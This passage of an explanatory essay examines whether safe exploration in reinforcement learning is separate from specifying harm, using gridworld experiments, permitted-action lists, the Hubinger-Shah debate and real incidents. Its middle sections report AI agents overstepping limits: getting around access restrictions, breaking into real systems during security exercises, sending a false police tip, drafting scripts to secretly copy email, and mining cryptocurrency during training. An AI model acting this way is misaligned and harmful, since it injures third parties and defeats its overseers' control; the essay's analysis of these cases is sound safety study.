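| Learned from demonstrations | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Written by hand | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The agent had zero violations, but it reached the goal only a fifth of the time. The spread of results over ten runs is what one would expect if two runs always succeeded and eight never did. An agent that makes little progress will rarely enter a danger zone, so the handwritten constraint was probably more useful, despite occasional violations.

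When the second room became dangerous, the learned constraint again produced no violations, but the researchers had generated new demonstrations that took the danger into account. Somebody still had to know where the fire was and convey this to the agent through the demonstrations.

The experiment also gave DistilBERT almost no chance to use its prior knowledge. The words "room (2, 2)" don't suggest danger, whereas a model might well avoid a room full of smoke without any demonstrations. The poison potion would have been a better test of the reply. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of its demonstrations and may not capture every aspect of safety.

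### Missing, mistaken and disregarded rules

An agent that knows a great deal about harm may still cause it, and more definitions will not always help. Suppose the cleaning robot ruins a socket with a wet mop. A definition of harm is missing only if nothing the robot had been told or had learned implied that this was bad. The robot may instead have had a rule about sockets that was wrong, or it may have misread the rule, forgotten it, or knowingly broken it.

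In several incidents in 2026, language-model agents did things their developers had not wanted. These incidents are useful evidence because the agents had plenty of prior knowledge and were working outside a gridworld, but the cause is seldom clear from the published accounts.

OpenAI told one of its models to post some results only to an internal channel. The model instead followed a public benchmark's instructions to post results publicly, and got around restrictions on external access to do so. It had been given a rule, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) does not establish whether it forgot the rule, thought the other instruction took priority, or disregarded the rule. OpenAI did find that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which makes forgetting plausible. The clearest example of a model disregarding a restriction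 it had understood is a separate case, in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was acting to get around a security check.

Anthropic's case is more mixed because it involved both a false statement and a missing rule. In July it disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models were wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access and were given no limits on where they could look. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

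One model, Mythos 5, noted in its reasoning that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It had the relevant definition of harm but was wrong about whether its environment was real. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that the systems were real and carried on in all four of its runs. Anthropic attributes this to an assumption that the real systems were part of the exercise, but describes such reasoning in only two of the runs, so it is hard to tell whether the model misread the situation or disregarded the harm. A third model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

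The most likely case of a missing rule came to light in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out example tasks on random web pages. The instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The model found a police form and used it to send an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police said they had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation.

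A designer could close this gap by adding forms to the list. A false police tip is also arguably destructive, in which case the model misread a rule it already had. Either way, the incident counts against the reply, because prior knowledge was supposed to fill such gaps, and human writing makes it clear that people should not invent evidence about a murder. The model may have failed to apply what it knew, or it may have treated the form as part of a pretend task.

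Developers sometimes do not know why a model behaves unsafely. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as saying that the behaviour might come from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but that OpenAI is not certain.

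SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. Across thousands of test runs, agents went beyond what users had authorised in 19.2% of cases. The rate alone does not show how many of these cases a better definition of harm would have prevented.

### Forbidding harms or permitting actions

The instructions for the web-page test mostly listed forbidden actions, and anything not listed was allowed. Designers can instead list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. Anthropic suggests stating which systems are in scope, which would work this way if every system not named were out of bounds.

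Suppose an office agent can take 1,000 kinds of action, of which 20 are harmful. If its designers forbid 19 of the 20, it can still take the one they missed. If they instead permit only 300 harmless actions, it can't do anything harmful, but it also can't take the other 680 harmless actions. Designers are likely to discover a gap in a forbidden list through an accident, and a gap in a permitted list when somebody complains that the agent can't do a task.

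A permitted list is therefore safer when a single harm could be catastrophic. Its designers do not need to imagine every danger, only to judge correctly that each entry is safe. They can get this wrong by making an entry too broad. If the list permits submitting web forms, it permits sending a false tip to the police. The designers would have to specify which forms the agent may submit and what it may write in them, or rely on the model's judgment for whatever they leave unspecified.

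ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a personal agent whose owner was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked whether it could move him up. The agent cancelled the booking of the person at the front. The booking system checked whether a user was allowed to make a reservation or join a waiting list, but not whether the reservation being cancelled was the user's own. If the system had rejected every cancellation it had no reason to allow, the other person would have kept their place.

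Unlike a list in a prompt, software that enforces a permitted list still works when the agent misreads or disregards its instructions, as long as the agent cannot get around the software. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October disclosure also included agents that submitted a federal form after being told not to.

Strict limits also have drawbacks. OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. After the false tip, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. That prevents further false tips but makes the evaluations less like real use.

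Forbidding unlisted actions limits an exploring agent even more, because those actions include the ones it could learn most from. A person could use a language model's prior knowledge to identify unlisted actions that are probably harmless, then approve them one at a time. This is slower than letting the agent decide for itself, and the delay can cause harm. For example, if nobody thought to permit an office robot to call an ambulance, it would have to wait for approval before calling one for someone who had collapsed.

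## Whether safe exploration remains a separate problem

A perfect list of permitted actions would make exploration safe, but only because whoever wrote it would already know what each action leads to. Most specifications only list bad outcomes, such as a flooded room, and the agent still has to find out which actions cause them.

The methods for safe exploration considered so far all get information about harm from people. Their need for this information does not show that safe exploration is only a specification problem, or that learning to write complete objectives would also solve it. An engineer designing a bridge needs to know how much weight it has to carry, but still has to work out how to make it carry that weight.

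### What a complete definition leaves undone

Safe exploration requires more than specification, because an agent with a complete definition of harm can still cause harm. An agent that knew only that a water tank must never overflow might open the valve when the tank was nearly full and be unable to close it in time.

The shield's rule against opening the valve above 93 litres would prevent this, but the rule combines a judgment about what is bad with facts about the pump and the valve. Counting such facts as part of the specification would make safe exploration a specification problem. It would do the same for learning to fly a helicopter, because by that standard a pilot who did not know the controls would lack part of the definition of a crash.

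The experiments with constrained agents and with agents that were penalized but not blocked also showed that a definition of what counts as unsafe is not enough, because both kinds of agent received feedback about harm only after causing it.

Even a method designed to prevent every mistake can fail for reasons unrelated to how it defines a mistake. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) defines mistakes as certain terminal states that the agent must never enter. The agent has one policy for pursuing goals and another for returning to safety, and a neural network estimates how many steps the return would take. The true number jumps from finite to infinite where return becomes impossible, but the network's estimates change smoothly, so it tends to misclassify some unsafe states as safe. The agent may then continue towards its goal when it is about to make a mistake. Adding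 more states to the list of mistakes would not correct this prediction error.

One problem reduces to another if a solution to the second can be used to solve the first. Plaut and colleagues (2025) chain such reductions. They use an algorithm for ordinary online learning, where catastrophe is impossible, to build one that avoids catastrophe by asking a mentor for help. They then use that algorithm to build an agent that also earns reward. The mentor supplies the information about harm, and the rest of the problem reduces to learning rather than to writing a better definition of harm.

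### Whose mistake is it?

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the usual definition of safe exploration made sense. As he understood it, an agent explores safely if it avoids accidental mistakes, and he asked from whose point of view a mistake is accidental.

For an engineer, an accident is any failure that nobody intended. This definition covers most of AI safety, since it includes cases such as a robot breaking a vase because its designers forgot to penalise breakage. For the agent, an accident would be a failure that it did not intend or would not endorse afterwards, but this makes sense only if the agent has intentions. Hubinger added that avoiding such failures is part of being capable. Researchers could instead count any failure that earns a low reward as an accident, but then the problem of safe exploration would include every failure to cope with a new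 situation.

Hubinger preferred to start by distinguishing two kinds of exploration, using terms from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Suppose the cleaning robot trains in episodes, each one a shift in an unfamiliar office. Within-episode exploration means finding out about the current office, for example by opening cupboards until it finds the mop. This takes a minute but helps the robot earn more reward in the same shift, so training for high reward encourages it automatically.

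Across-episode exploration means gathering data to improve the policy in later shifts. Suppose the robot's usual mopping technique cleans 80 tiles per shift. A new technique has a 10% chance of cleaning 120 and a 90% chance of cleaning only 60, for an average of 66, so trying it loses an average of 14 tiles in that shift. But if the robot has 100 shifts left after the trial and keeps the new technique only if it works, the trial later gains an average of 0.1 × 40 × 100 = 400 tiles. Training that rewards each shift separately gives the robot no reason to accept the initial loss, so designers have to add exploration deliberately, for example by making some of the robot's actions random.

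Hubinger proposed defining safe exploration as improving across-episode exploration. He thought existing research mainly tried to make this kind of exploration less damaging to the reward.

Hubinger also counted constraints as part of the base objective, which the training process uses to adjust the agent. On this view, limiting how many vases the robot may break is much like adding a penalty for broken vases to the reward, which nearly reduces safe exploration to specification. But he granted that constraints also contribute to safe exploration to the extent that they restrict what the agent tries across episodes. A cost function can therefore both define broken vases as bad and restrain the robot while it learns, and only the first is specification.

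Shah replied that he had reported machine learning researchers' use of the definition in terms of accidental mistakes, but had not recommended it. The definition takes the engineer's point of view. He agreed that it would not make sense for very powerful AI systems, but thought it suited current ones, such as a self-driving car that should learn without a single collision. Engineers can use their own knowledge to guide training, and his examples included shields and human blockers.

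Shah then asked for an example of improving across-episode exploration without preventing accidental mistakes, or the reverse. Hubinger did not offer one, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear enough meaning. One possible example is a robot that learns a harmless video game with fewer wasted moves. Its across-episode exploration has improved, but it has not avoided any accident that matters. Taken literally, Hubinger's definition therefore seems too broad.

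Alex Ray, first author of the Safety Gym paper, saw a closer connection between efficiency and safety. Ray joked that with current methods, an agent learns not to run into a wall by running into a wall millions of times. If it could learn this from ten collisions, it would learn faster and more safely. But greater efficiency helps only where the first few collisions are tolerable, and the proposal to equate safety with low regret has the same limit.

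Ray also doubted that the division into episodes would last, since people learn without one. If the cleaning robot worked continuously, opening cupboards and testing a mopping technique would both be ways to do its later work better. Shah expected one difference to remain: the training process rewards some exploration, while designers have to add the rest.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knows. A system is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It makes a mistake if it does not know that its actions will have harmful consequences. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The definition of misalignment still depends on what the developer intended.

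The paper leaves mistakes out of scope on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, including shields and gradual deployment, should make severe harm from them unlikely. This is a reason to treat mistakes separately, but it offers no reassurance about single injuries, because the paper counts harm as severe only if it significantly affects humanity.

Surveys also list safe exploration and specification separately, though not always consistently. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes objectives that fail to match human intent from harm caused by trial and error. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) has separate categories for unsafe exploration and misspecification, but its discussion of unsafe exploration includes unintended behaviour caused by an incorrect reward.

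### When exploration shapes the objective

Whether an agent learns the right goal can also depend on how it explores. Hubinger gave the example of an agent that learns to solve small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the end. In a larger maze, the arrow is somewhere else. If the agent has learned to seek the arrow, exploring will help it find the arrow, but it has no reason to try both the arrow and the end of the maze to see which one its designers wanted. Exploration then makes the agent more capable without correcting its goal.

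In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish exploring what to do from exploring why to do it. They argue that a reward determines a model's motives much less than its actions, because different motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour. If so, two models trained on the same reward could end up with different motives because they explored differently. Researchers would then need to study exploration as well as reward functions, since both could be used to influence a model's motives.

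Some methods use exploration to find the specification. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications From 1-bit Danger Signals* (2026), a language model proposes plans, receives occasional warnings that something was dangerous, and writes itself rules in ordinary language. It never observes the hidden safety standard. The warnings must still come from a person or system that can recognise danger, but nobody has to write the rules first.

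### Four combinations

The difference between defining harm and exploring carefully is easier to see if each can succeed or fail separately.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) describes a simulated robot that must reach a goal across terrain with hazards such as craters, quicksand and landmines. The robot starts in a safe region, and a state is unsafe if its value on a safety function exceeds 4. This definition is complete within the simulation, and the method is meant to keep the robot from encountering the hazards. By contrast, the agents that Leike and colleagues trained on the island received a complete constraint but did not use it.

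Developers can also be careful without having anticipated every harm. OpenAI restricted a new long-running model to limited internal use, but still observed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and then restored limited access. This example only partly illustrates an incomplete specification, because at least one failure involved a rule the model had been told. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports a case with less protection, where an agent diverted computing power during training to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation.

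| Specification | Careful exploration | Careless exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The robot in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* starts on safe ground and tries to stay below a known danger threshold | The agents of Leike and colleagues enter the water more than 100 times |
| Incomplete | OpenAI limits access to a model but meets failures its evaluations missed | The agent in *Let It Flow* mines cryptocurrency during training |

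Fixing the cost function and making exploration safer prevent different kinds of damage, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the cleaning robot's cost function penalises ruined sockets but omits vases, and the quickest route breaks one vase per shift. Over 1,000 shifts, a robot that explores carelessly ruins 20 sockets before it learns to avoid damaging them, and it breaks 1,000 vases. Careful exploration could save all the sockets, but the robot would still break 1,000 vases. If the designers add vases to the cost function but don't make exploration more careful, the robot might ruin 20 sockets and break 20 vases, so they need both changes to prevent all the damage.

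Careful exploration sometimes prevents harms that the designers left out of the specification. For example, a robot that asks its mentor before doing anything unprecedented might ask about the first vase, while a robot that is careful only about sockets has no reason to ask.

A fuller objective does not always make training safer. In one experiment, *The Missing Half* (2026) measured how often a model's code leaked sensitive information over the course of training. The experiment added a reward for following instructions, including system-level restrictions, to encourage the model to consider those restrictions, but leaks became more frequent as training progressed. This was a single test case, and the added reward may have been a poor measure of compliance, but the result is a reason to monitor training even after improving the objective.

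According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning combine alignment training with containment and monitoring, which can limit harm even when the objective is wrong.

### Two fatal crashes

Real accidents can have causes that this table does not capture. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the categories from the 2016 survey with real cases. Its cases for safe exploration are two fatal crashes involving companies that collected driving data on public roads. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona outside a crosswalk.

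Uber and Tesla did not need a better definition of harm to know that killing somebody was unacceptable. Both companies also had safeguards. The Uber vehicle had an operator, who was distracted by a phone, and managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated both crashes, blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla case, it cited the driver's over-reliance on automation and the car's ineffective method of checking the driver's engagement.

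On paper, Uber had a clear standard and a way to enforce it. A table that describes only the system's design would therefore not show that people were not using the safeguards properly. Raji and Dobbe also object to letting a small group of developers decide what counts as safe enough. The woman in Arizona had no say in whether the data was worth the risk to her.

Two hand-picked cases cannot show how often such failures occur, and they count as exploration failures only under Raji and Dobbe's broad definition, which covers any harm that arises from a system's learning process, including data collection. Raji and Dobbe do not show that either car was trying an uncertain manoeuvre to learn from it. The failure to recognise the pedestrian may fit better under distributional shift. Still, better definitions of harm would probably not have prevented either crash.

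### Would a smaller specification be enough?

Even if safe exploration needs a specification, it may need a smaller one than a full objective. An objective has to rank acceptable outcomes against each other, whereas a rule for exploration only has to exclude unacceptable ones. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to rank ten outcomes, but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label each one acceptable or unacceptable. Designers could label all ten by answering ten yes-or-no questions, while ranking them could require 22.

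This saves work on each outcome, but it does not help with outcomes that the designers never think of.

There may also be no clear boundary to mark. Ray expected a continuous range between wanted and unwanted behaviour. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but one whose movements gradually wear out its joints has done something only slightly bad. Designers who want to allow some wear have to decide how much, and for what benefit, so they again have to write an objective.

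The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) finds no single concise definition of safety. Its examples range from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". The first is easy to check but leaves out most harms. The second covers all of them, but a computer could not apply it without much more information about what is bad.

Another possible advantage is that designers can err on the side of caution when they write a rule for exploration. If they wrongly mark the kitchen as dangerous, the robot learns less about kitchens, but the mistake is unlikely to hurt anybody. They cannot err safely in the same way with a reward function, because a reward that is too high or too low can encourage the wrong behaviour.

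But caution is safe only if the agent has a safe alternative. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box may still do harm if it stops suddenly. An agent that asks a person for permission also needs a safe way to wait for the answer. If a robot's job is to put out fires, doing nothing may be the most harmful choice.

*Learning When Not to Learn* avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent can always abstain for a guaranteed reward of zero. Acting earns at most 1 but could cause an unlimited loss. Even then, the paper proves that if every situation is sufficiently unfamiliar, the agent can avoid harm by always abstaining but has no safe way to learn where acting would be beneficial.

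A rule for exploration might also be temporary. Such a rule can protect against an agent's ignorance, but it cannot permanently make up for an incomplete objective. For example, a robot should stay away from sockets until it understands electricity. Designers could then remove the rule and rely on the robot's ordinary objective, provided that objective penalises ruined sockets. But if the objective omits vases, removing a temporary rule against breaking them would leave the robot free to break one whenever doing so saved time.

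Removing the rule after training also assumes that training ends. *AI Safety for Everyone* classifies incorrect behaviour from continuous deployment and learning as unsafe exploration. Raji and Dobbe describe how Tesla trains new models on data from cars it has already sold, then updates the whole fleet. If a system keeps learning this way, its designers may never be able to remove the rule safely.
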